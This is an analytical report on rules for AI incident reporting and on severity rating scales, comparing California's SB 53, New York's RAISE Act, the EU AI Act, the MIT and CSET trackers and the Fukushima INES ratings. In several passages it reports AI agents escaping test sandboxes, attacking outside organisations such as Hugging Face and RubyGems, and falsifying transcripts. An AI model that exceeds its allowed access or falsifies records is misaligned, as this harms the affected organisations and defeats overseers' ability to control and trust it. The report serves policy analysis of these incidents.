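A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers potential harm only when the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and takes over the pumps at a waterworks, but nobody has been hurt yet. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply until someone is injured.

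In a short report, the developer gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say how many people were hurt, how severe it thinks the incident is or how sure it is. It "may" amend the report if it learns more, so a developer that reports one injury and later discovers 40 could leave the first report as it is.

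The state office must review every developer's report, but the law doesn't require it to rate the incident. Members of the public can also send reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office doesn't have to review those. The reporting rules, as published on Counsel Stack, exempt all such reports from the state's public records law. The public gets only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

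### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition.

New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the law in 2025. It also covered cases in which a model's autonomous behavior provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so it would have included more near misses. A 72-hour deadline brings reports in sooner, but it doesn't apply to incidents below the reporting threshold.

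Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. In September, leading AI companies committed to controls and audits in an accord with the White House. In October, the federal government began its own process, which includes voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA.

SB 53 can make some voluntary practices binding. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if it sets equivalent or stricter standards. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it.

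### Hugging Face and the California threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told the news site Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, one reason the escape fell outside SB 53 is that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only deception in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software.

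Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three types of incident that require realised harm, since nobody reported a death or injury and the known damage was far from catastrophic. It is less certain for the rule on deception. The falsified transcripts that METR found might count as deception, but reasonable people could disagree about whether they demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, because that is a judgement about potential harm.

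METR published this finding 16 days after the hearing, so Snow could not have taken it into account. If OpenAI had later decided that the incident qualified, it would have had 15 days from then to report it. But SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to look again at an incident it has decided not to report.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the reports are confidential and a company that files nothing may have had nothing to report.

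### What companies told the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October it was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office has thus come to use requests for information to get details that a first report left out.

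OpenAI did not report two other incidents to the AI Office. Both happened in May, and the public learned of them only in September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages.

The independent researchers who revealed the RubyGems incident say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

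Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident seems to have been the most serious of its known incidents. That is plausible, but two unreported incidents are weak evidence, and the law may not have required OpenAI to report either. An initial report marked "severity disputed" would have worked well for the RubyGems incident. The AI Office could then have asked for the agents' logs without first deciding who was right.

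Companies have disclosed other incidents on their own schedule. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

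Anthropic published a detailed report on its own models' breakouts and also reported itself over visa forms its AI had submitted. A wrongly submitted form can cause trouble for an applicant or an embassy, but it would rarely meet California's legal threshold of deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. Voluntary reports like Anthropic's are useful, but the company decides when to publish them and how severe to make the incident sound.

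### Whether the AI Act covers an escape from a test

Legal commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU of the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because the attack did not lead to any of the four kinds of harm the Act lists. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding.

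The word "indirectly" in the definition somewhat supports a broader reading. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so an attack that exposed many people's personal data could qualify, although most of the known breakouts exposed none. The argument from property damage is weaker. Under the draft guidance on high-risk systems, such damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, but Hugging Face was able to repair its systems.

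The Code of Practice gives a clearer reason to report because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting them. OpenAI signed the code and would have found it hard to justify not reporting. A developer that hasn't signed could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

The Act also may not apply to a model that is still being tested, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Of the two models in the attack, only GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its models on Hugging Face.

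If the Act covered only the released model, OpenAI would have had to find out which model did what before it knew whether it had to report. That could have taken weeks, because hundreds of copies were running and some of their records had been falsified.

### How an uncertain rating becomes a decision not to report

An official who can't tell whether an incident is level 2 or level 5 can publish a range and state low confidence, but a company has to either report the incident or not. If the law requires reports only for confirmed harm, a company that doesn't yet know whether harm occurred doesn't have to report.

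A reporting threshold tied to confirmed harm biases companies towards under-alerting. In the first days, the confirmed harm is only a minimum, so a company can follow the law without reporting an incident that later turns out to be grave.

Suppose a law required a report on the triage model only after a confirmed lasting injury or death, with a deadline of 15 days:

| Day | What the provider knows | Duty to report |
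|---|---|---|
| 1 | One temporary harm; up to 1,540 patients exposed | None |
| 9 | A lasting injury from week five | Report due by day 24 |
| 16 | The injured patient has died | Report still not due |

In the earlier calculation, the chance of at least one death was as high as 95%. The provider could know this on day 1 and still have no duty to report, because it couldn't identify a particular patient who had died.

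The provider also learns of the lasting injury only if someone searches the old records. Under Article 73, the duty to investigate begins after the report, so an unreported incident doesn't trigger it. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer that stops looking early may never discover one, so a careful developer will have more to report than a careless one.

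An unreported incident also has no first rating to revise. An authority that has a file on an incident can raise the rating when new evidence arrives, but an authority without one may not learn that the evidence exists. The German website and RubyGems incidents both happened about two months before the Hugging Face attack. If the AI Office had known of them in May, it might have asked why OpenAI's agents kept reaching the internet. It is far from certain that this would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI may not have known the full facts of either case at the time.

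Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future laws. A threshold of confirmed harm works against that aim, because much of the useful evidence comes from near misses. If California's first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether 2026 was a safe year for AI or whether companies simply judged that nothing had crossed the threshold.

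There are good reasons for a threshold. The Commission's draft warns that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities would receive reports that need no action, and the National Vulnerability Database shows that too many reports can overwhelm a small staff. But lawmakers can decide how severe the harm must be separately from how strong the evidence must be. A law can restrict reports to deaths and catastrophic damage and still require one as soon as such harm is reasonably likely. Drug companies already report serious reactions on suspicion, and they can downgrade or withdraw a report if the suspicion proves wrong.

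## Severity scales for AI incidents

Neither the EU nor California gives officials a scale for rating AI incidents, but researchers have built several for studying past incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model rates incidents from the AI Incident Database on a five-level scale for each of 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy.

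Ten of the 13 categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left the severity and spread of harm to later versions, so the tracker's developers added the levels themselves. The AI Incident Database still displays an older CSET severity scale, which gives one rating for the whole incident. The short MIT descriptions below come from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The tracker also uses numerical criteria for some categories.

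| Level | MIT tracker | Older CSET scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: little or no visible impact | Negligible: minor inconvenience or expense |
| 2 | Minor: limited and easily remedied | Minor: limited damage to property, politics or civil liberties |
| 3 | Substantial: significant, needs intervention | Moderate: people injured, or interests materially affected |
| 4 | Severe: serious and possibly lasting | Severe: a few people killed or gravely injured, or regional disruption |
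| 5 | Catastrophic: widespread and possibly irreversible, including death | Critical: many people killed |

The two scales rate near misses differently, and neither shows both how much harm occurred and how much nearly occurred. The older definitions of "minor" and above include harm that nearly occurred, so a car that almost kills a pedestrian gets the same "severe" rating as a car that does. The MIT levels describe only realised harm, so the near miss would rate as negligible.

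The OECD uses names instead of numbers. An "incident" involves actual harm, and a "hazard" involves potential harm. A more severe event is a "serious AI incident" or, if it involves large-scale harm and widespread disruption to society, an "AI disaster". With so few levels, a rating can stay the same even when the known harm grows a great deal. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* adds 29 criteria for describing an incident, which can record more detail.

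### Checking the model's ratings

The MIT tracker grew out of a tool that Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A language model summarises the reports of an incident and lists the harms. Then, in a separate step, it rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for the analysis, so a reader can often see why a rating is wrong.

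In informal spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, and some ratings were further off. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, so a 20% error rate would affect about 320 of them. Disagreement was more common for harms rated from the wording of reports, such as damage to democratic norms, than for harms that people can count.

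The tracker's harm page now states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow. The overview page still states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Readers can't judge the comparison without the article, because two experts may often disagree.

The raw percentage of matching ratings would not settle the matter either. On this scale, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and most AI incidents presumably cause no environmental damage, for example. Suppose two raters each choose "negligible" for 90% of incidents and "minor" for the rest, entirely at random. They will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

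κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 90% of incidents, κ would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Mengesha and colleagues calculated kappa for a related task, in which raters decided whether an incident matched a specific question about harm. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, human pairs averaged 0.56 and human-model pairs averaged 0.69. For chatbots, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81. The model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other, but each average comes from at most six pairs. One human-model pair agreed perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the human rater had seen the model's answers.

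Mylius's tool used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. A newer version may rate the same reports differently, even when there is no new information about the incident. A rating from a language model should therefore include the model version as well as the edition of the scale.

### Uncertainty labels and old ratings

Editors of the AI Incident Database work mostly from news reports, lawsuits and other public sources. They often can't find out how many people an incident harmed or how the AI system worked, and some of that information no longer exists. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the core editing method does not explicitly record this uncertainty. Researchers who add their own classifications to the database can record it.

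One of these classifications covers the technical causes of failures. Its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Other editors can later upgrade a "potential" cause to "known" or downgrade it. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the classification covered 188 of more than 750 incidents.

These labels do not show how confident an editor is in a severity rating. An editor might be sure that a faulty camera caused a crash but have no idea how badly it hurt the driver. CSET's annotators separate observable harms, such as an injury, from intangible ones, such as a violation of rights, and often cannot tell whether an intangible harm happened or was only possible. The older severity scale also has an "unclear/unknown" option, which editors chose for 16 incidents, compared with 12 rated "moderate" and six rated "severe". Choosing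 it is more honest than guessing, but readers still can't tell whether the incident might have been grave.

Neither the MIT tracker's pages nor Paeth and colleagues describe a dated history of severity ratings like the National Vulnerability Database's public change log. A researcher could find changed ratings by comparing two of the AI Incident Database's downloadable snapshots, but the comparison would not show who changed them or why. MIT's earlier tracker page, which has ten categories instead of 13, is still online, and a visitor who finds it could easily mistake its scale for the current one.

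### A test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know which AI incidents should trigger an international response. They reviewed AI laws and the rules of other industries, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight questions, which an official answers in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the official about that?
2. Is the incident in scope?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
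4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has any category of harm reached level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale? If so, escalate.
6. Does the harm cross borders, or is it spreading in a way that needs international action?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, with a fault that other systems may share? If so, send an alert.

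The researchers then applied these questions to ten incidents, including several they expected to be difficult.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Crossed a "red line" |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
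| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Warning of worse to come |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No established AI link |
| Israeli military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police before a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
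| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 as a cluster |
| The same campaign seeded false claims into AI training data | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 |

Severity was the main reason for only two of the five escalations, and those two overlap, since the data poisoning was part of the influence campaign. The other three would have happened without a severity scale.

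The framework as written does not support discarding two of the cases. The researchers discarded the military case because of its field, though the framework's second question excludes no field and they thought the case was probably the most severe of the ten. They also discarded the ricin case, in which nobody knew whether the suspect had used AI. Under the framework, officials should provisionally keep a low-confidence case while they gather evidence. The researchers ask whether officials need a "hold for investigation" status. Officials do need one, because a discarded case has no rating for them to revisit.

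### Why grave harms stayed at level 3

The deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached only level 3, though in several categories. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Journalists and plaintiffs also linked chatbots to deaths.

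The researchers explain that the thresholds for level 4 suit harms such as injuries and financial losses, and have no equivalent for distress or humiliation. The scale also had no rule for combining several level 3 ratings, or for raising a rating because the victims were children. In a sample of recovered Grok content, nearly 10% depicted minors in sexual activities. MIT's current version has separate categories for psychological harm and for child sexual exploitation and abuse, which partly addresses this criticism.

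The paper is inconsistent about the level 3 ratings. Elsewhere it rates the deepfakes 4 or 5 when counted together, and in a results table it rates the psychological harm 4 because of the deaths and hospital stays. The same team therefore rated the same facts one or two levels differently, depending on whether it looked at single cases or the total.

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current rules miss grave incidents:

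- **Rules that wait for confirmed harm.** A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.
- **Assessment of one incident at a time.** Thousands of minor harms with the same cause may never count as a serious one.
- **Legal terms that nobody can measure quickly.** An engineer can't tell from a system log whether a breach of fundamental rights has taken place.
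- **Rules designed for events with a beginning and an end.** Psychological harm from chatbots continues every week, so there is no single date on which to report it.

Their remedy for the first problem is the immediate escalation in question 3, which asks whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. That wording needs to be clearer. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could presumably have stopped its tests at any time, but for nine days it did not know that its own models were responsible. One official might call that a loss of control, while another might disagree because OpenAI could still have stopped the tests.

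Ten incidents are too few to show how often any of these problems occurs, and the researchers applied their own framework rather than giving it to independent raters. The test gives stronger evidence that the problems exist than that the eight questions solve them.

### Tolerance levels for continuing harms

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating only when it rises abnormally. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some every day, so they watch for losses above a set tolerance instead of reporting each stolen card as a crisis. Without a tolerance level, a continuing harm either triggers a permanent alarm or becomes so normal that people stop noticing it.

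Suppose a developer checks a random sample of one million users each week and normally finds 700 (0.07%) with signs of a mental health emergency. Chance alone would typically make the count vary by about 26 (√700). If the developer set its tolerance three times that far above the baseline, at about 780, chance would push the count higher in only about one week in 740. A count of 850 would therefore deserve an investigation.

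The investigation might find no new harm, since the count would also rise if the developer had only improved its detection. Conversely, the developer could miss a slow increase. If it recalculates its baseline every few months, the rate could double over several years without ever crossing the threshold. A steady rate can also hide growth in the number of people affected. If the rate stays at 0.07% while the number of users doubles, the number of people affected doubles too.

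A tolerance level also doesn't establish whether the baseline is acceptable. Each developer now decides that for itself, using its own definitions. Anthropic found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted sense of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 Claude conversations. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of users and measures something else. Gomez and colleagues therefore want common definitions first, then continuous measurement, and only then thresholds.

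*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experts assign each type of harm to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The experts would use statistical models but make the decision themselves, because the researchers found that models alone could not reliably distinguish a real increase in risk from increased use or media attention. A phase describes whether a type of harm is spreading and whether it is under control, so officials would still need a severity rating for an individual event.

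### Fukushima: from 4 to 7 in a month

The nuclear event scale, INES, has fixed descriptions and allows provisional ratings. Japan's regulator revised its rating of the Fukushima Daiichi accident twice in 2011. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, it gave the Unit 1 reactor a provisional Level 4, an accident with local consequences. On 18 March it gave Units 1, 2 and 3 a provisional Level 5 each, because all three had lost cooling and their cores were damaged. *Fukushima Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reports that the regulator also cited an abnormal rise in radiation at the edge of the site.

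On 12 April the regulator replaced the three ratings with a single provisional Level 7, the highest on the scale. An accident reaches this level if it releases radioactivity equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. Caesium-137 does more lasting damage, so the method counts each unit of it as about 40 units of iodine. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), the official announcement, gives two estimates:

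| Terabecquerels | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Total as iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 |
| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 |

The regulator calculated its figure from an analysis of the reactors, while the commission worked backwards from radiation measurements in the environment. The totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are well above the threshold, so the level was much more certain than the size of the release.

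According to Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011), new data on the release prompted the change, not a deterioration at the plant. IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) notes that the new rating also treated the three reactors as one event. Combining them did not by itself produce the Level 7 rating. If the three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels in total, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, which is above the threshold on its own. But a count of accidents would have changed from three at Level 5 to one at Level 7.

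World Socialist Web Site's *Severity of Japan’s nuclear disaster raised to highest level* (2011) accused officials of playing down the disaster by delaying the upgrade and by insisting that it was not comparable to Chernobyl. The outlet is strongly partisan, and its second complaint is weak because the estimated release was only 7% to 12% of Chernobyl's. Officials had to explain the difference because Level 7, like the red earthquake alert for Myanmar, has no upper limit.

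The complaint about delay is more serious. The Level 5 ratings stood for 25 days. The regulator needed time to estimate the release, and it had marked the ratings as provisional. But the ratings of 18 March were based largely on damage inside the reactors, and a reader could easily have thought they covered the total release too. The regulator would have prevented that misunderstanding, without any new data, by writing "At least Level 5, release not yet estimated".

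Japan had a duty to notify other countries even when its provisional rating of the accident was low. Gomez and colleagues point out that this duty depends on whether radiation could cross a border, while INES is for communicating with the public. Keeping the duty separate from the rating lets a regulator revise the rating without reopening the question of whether it should have reported the accident.

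### What a revision needs to mean anything

Readers can interpret a revised rating only if the descriptions of the levels have stayed fixed or the authority says how they changed. If MIT re-rated an old chatbot incident today, the incident could receive a 4 for psychological harm, a category that the ten-category version did not have. The new rating would reflect a change in the scale rather than new evidence, as the change in month 8 of the triage case did.

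An authority also needs a rule for combining harms. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used an export of the MIT data with 30 severity scores for each incident, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. Taking the worst score is simple and helps in deciding which incidents to look at first, but Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. For other uses, readers need the separate ratings, and a revision should state which of them changed.

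Whether a rating covers one event or a cluster can matter even more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and adds later lawsuits and investigations to the same record. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because a wrong merger erases an incident, while a missed merger only leaves a duplicate. This is sensible for counting incidents, but when rating severity it can hide a grave pattern, as with the deepfakes. An authority can avoid the choice by keeping every record, linking the related ones and rating the cluster separately.

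It then has to decide how far back to look. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents that occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days if they share a setting or type of user, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour. OpenAI's agents took over the German website and targeted RubyGems about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An official would have grouped those earlier incidents with the Hugging Face attack if they saw a shared behaviour, but not if they saw a shared technical cause.

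Late reports make any such window unreliable. In the 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average reporting delay was 170 days, nearly twice the longest window. Officials would often rate an incident by itself before learning of a related earlier one. They need a way to reopen that rating. Gomez and colleagues found that their own framework lacked one when they tested it on the Russian campaign.

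## Choosing between rating too high and rating too low

An official who rates an AI incident early will sometimes be wrong, but can influence whether the rating is too high or too low. Earthquake agencies, drug regulators and software security teams have the same choice, though they differ in how soon they get better evidence and who controls that evidence.

| | Earthquakes | Medicines | Software flaws | AI incidents |
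|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates first | Public agencies | Companies for single cases, regulators for warnings | Vendors, other numbering authorities, government agencies | Usually the developer |
| How fast | Seconds to minutes | 15 days for a serious case, months or years for a warning | On publication or later | Days to months |
| Later evidence | More instruments, death counts | Hospital records, trials | Working attacks, tests on real systems | Logs, victims' records, outside reviews |
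| Does an independent answer emerge? | Yes for magnitude, less surely for deaths | Sometimes, after years | Often, within days | Rarely |
| Who may revise | The same agency | The company or the regulator | The original rater; others may add a score | The developer, seldom anyone else |
| Usual direction of error | Low for the largest earthquakes, high for false automatic alarms | Either | Either, depending on the rater | Low for the extent of harm, sometimes high for what the AI did |

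The last entry for AI is based on only a handful of incidents, but there is much more data for software. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores of 266 organisations with those of the National Vulnerability Database. For 194 of the organisations (73%), the two scores for the median flaw that both had scored differed in at least one of the eight inputs. The type of organisation affected how often its scores differed and in which direction.

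A blanket correction, such as adding one level to every first rating, would improve some ratings and make others worse. An authority can instead weigh the consequences of rating too high against those of rating too low.

### The basic rule

Suppose an authority must decide whether to send an alert, meaning a message that asks people to act. A needless alert costs C. A severe event without an alert costs L more than the same event with one. If *p* is the probability that the event is severe, the expected cost of alerting is (1 − *p*) × C and the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × L. Alerting is cheaper when

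*p* > C / (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. Take 100 events that each have an 11% chance of being severe. Alerting on all of them produces 89 needless alerts, for a total loss of 89. Staying silent misses 11 severe events, for a total loss of 99. The authority should therefore send all 100 alerts, even though about nine in ten will be needless.

Weather forecasters usually write the threshold as C/L, because they count the cost of a precaution every time someone takes it, even when the storm comes. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this version to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the threshold is 60/600, or 10%. The two formulas give the same threshold, because a missed wolf costs the village $540 more than one the villagers chase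 away, and 60/(60 + 540) is also 10%.

The share of needless alerts is nine in ten only for events just above the threshold. The share across all alerts is lower because some events are much more likely to be severe. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated ten million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds a certain level. They assumed a system that has exact data on each earthquake's size and location but cannot predict exactly how strongly the ground will shake at one place.

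| Probability of damage that triggers an alert | Share of alerts that are false | Share of damaging earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

The system with the fewest false alerts is nearly useless. If damage would cost a user 100 times as much as the precaution, alerting at 50% would cut the cost of damage by 28%, while alerting at 5% would cut it by 80%, even though 79% of those alerts would be false.

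A reviewer judging an alert policy needs to consider its false alarms, how many severe events the authority missed, how much harm each error caused, and whether the probabilities were accurate. If the authority gives events a 10% chance of being severe and far fewer than one in ten are, it is overestimating the danger and sending alerts that its own rule doesn't justify.

Such overestimates are easy to make when severe events are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 reported AI faults is severe, and a screening test flags 90% of the severe faults and 5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 faults, the test will flag about 50 harmless ones and usually the severe one. A flagged fault then has only about a 1.8% chance of being severe, well below the threshold. The authority should look more closely at flagged faults before alerting anyone.

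An authority may also have reason to alert more often than the rule suggests, because the rule minimises the average cost and the authority may care more about avoiding a disaster. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the example of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss was lowest when the system gave warnings on 8% of harmless days, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at 23%.

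### Alerts and ratings

The rule is for deciding when an authority should alert, and it doesn't justify inflating the severity rating. Suppose that on the first day of the triage case an official expects the final rating for realised harm to be level 2 with a probability of 40%, level 3 with 30%, level 4 with 22% and level 5 with 8%. If the official may publish only one number and applies the 10% threshold to each level, they would publish 4, because the chance of level 4 or higher is 30% and the chance of level 5 is below the threshold.

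But readers would take a 4 to mean that someone has probably died or that many people have lasting injuries, when the most likely rating is 2. "Most likely level 2, with a 30% chance of level 4 or higher" gives them the official's estimate. Roulston and Smith make the same point about weather. A forecaster who publishes only "storm" or "no storm" has to guess users' costs, but publishing a probability lets users decide for themselves whether to act.

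The Japan Meteorological Agency's "huge" category for tsunamis is deliberately cautious, and that is a reasonable exception. But an AI authority can usually publish a one-sentence statement and update it the next day.

### When fewer people respond

The calculation so far assumes that everyone responds to an alert. Suppose instead that only a share *q* of people respond, and that only they lose anything from a needless alert. The threshold stays at 10%, because *q* reduces the losses and the benefits by the same proportion, but each alert does less good. For an event with a 30% chance of being severe, an alert saves 1.6 units on average if 80% of people respond and 1.0 if 50% do.

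Some costs don't depend on how many people respond to an alert. A developer may lose customers as soon as the alert is public, even if no hospital acts on it. If the whole cost C is of this kind, the threshold becomes C/(C + *q*L). That is about 12% when 80% of people respond and 18% when 50% do.

The rule can fail if needless alerts make people less likely to respond. Suppose an authority sees 120 uncertain incidents a year. Twenty each have a 50% chance of being severe and the other 100 each have a 12% chance, so all are above the 10% threshold. The table again assumes that only people who respond lose anything from a needless alert.

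| The authority alerts on | Share who respond | Cost of the 20 likelier incidents | Cost of the other 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 likelier incidents | 80% | 26 | 108 | 134 |
| All 120 | 80% | 26 | 92 | 118 |
| All 120 | 50% | 50 | 98 | 148 |

If the response rate stays at 80%, the authority should alert on all 120 incidents. If the extra alerts reduce the rate to 50%, it should alert only on the 20 incidents more likely to be severe, because it loses more from people ignoring those alerts than it gains from alerting on the other 100. The two options break even at a response rate of 64%. If the rate falls to 50%, the other 100 incidents would each need about a 15% chance of being severe to be worth an alert.

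Roulston and Smith found that this effect can be much larger. In one version of their model, the share of people who respond to warnings equals the warning threshold, so 60% respond if the forecaster warns only when the probability of the event is 60% or above. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution is then about 58%. That is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, a threshold that would otherwise look far too high.

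This result depends heavily on how people react to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith call poorly understood. For rare events and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. An authority should therefore measure how many hospitals or companies act on its alerts before it decides to send fewer. Giving probabilities may also help, since *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that false alarms did more damage to recommendations given without them.

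### Who pays for each error

The rule adds up everyone's losses, but the two errors affect different people. A needless alert about the triage model mainly burdens the developer and the hospitals, while failing to send a needed alert mainly harms the patients.

Suppose the developer pays the whole cost of a needless alert (1) but compensates patients only for the one injury in five that someone traces to the model. Its expected cost for a missed event is then 1.8 instead of 9. Its own threshold for issuing an alert is 1/2.8, or 36%, so it could save money by staying silent about an event with a 30% chance of being severe.

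An official may have the opposite bias. If newspapers blame the authority for every missed death but the developer pays most of the cost of a false alarm, the official might count a needless alert as only 0.2. That would put the official's threshold at about 2%, and most of the resulting alerts could do more harm than they prevent.

A fine for failing to report can correct the developer's threshold. In this example, the fine must raise the expected cost of not reporting by 7.2. If inspectors discover one in five failures to report, the fine must be 36, four times the harm from a missed event. A smaller fine would work if inspectors discovered more of these failures.

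### Separate alert levels for separate audiences

The people who receive an alert also lose different amounts by acting on it. In the examples from Minson and colleagues, a printer can stop the presses for $200 to avoid $1,000 in damage, which is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 20%. A person can get under a desk with almost no effort and should do so at a much lower probability. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so early warnings may not be worth using there at all.

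Earthquake warnings already allow for some of these differences. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for extending ShakeAlert to Alaska describes several alert products for different users. It also sets the alert threshold below strong shaking, because waiting until strong shaking is forecast would leave people too little time to prepare. According to ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds*, phone apps and other delivery methods may have different thresholds, so one may issue an alert when another does not.

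In the triage case, the authority might want to know how likely it is that other hospitals have the same fault. These cost ratios are invented:

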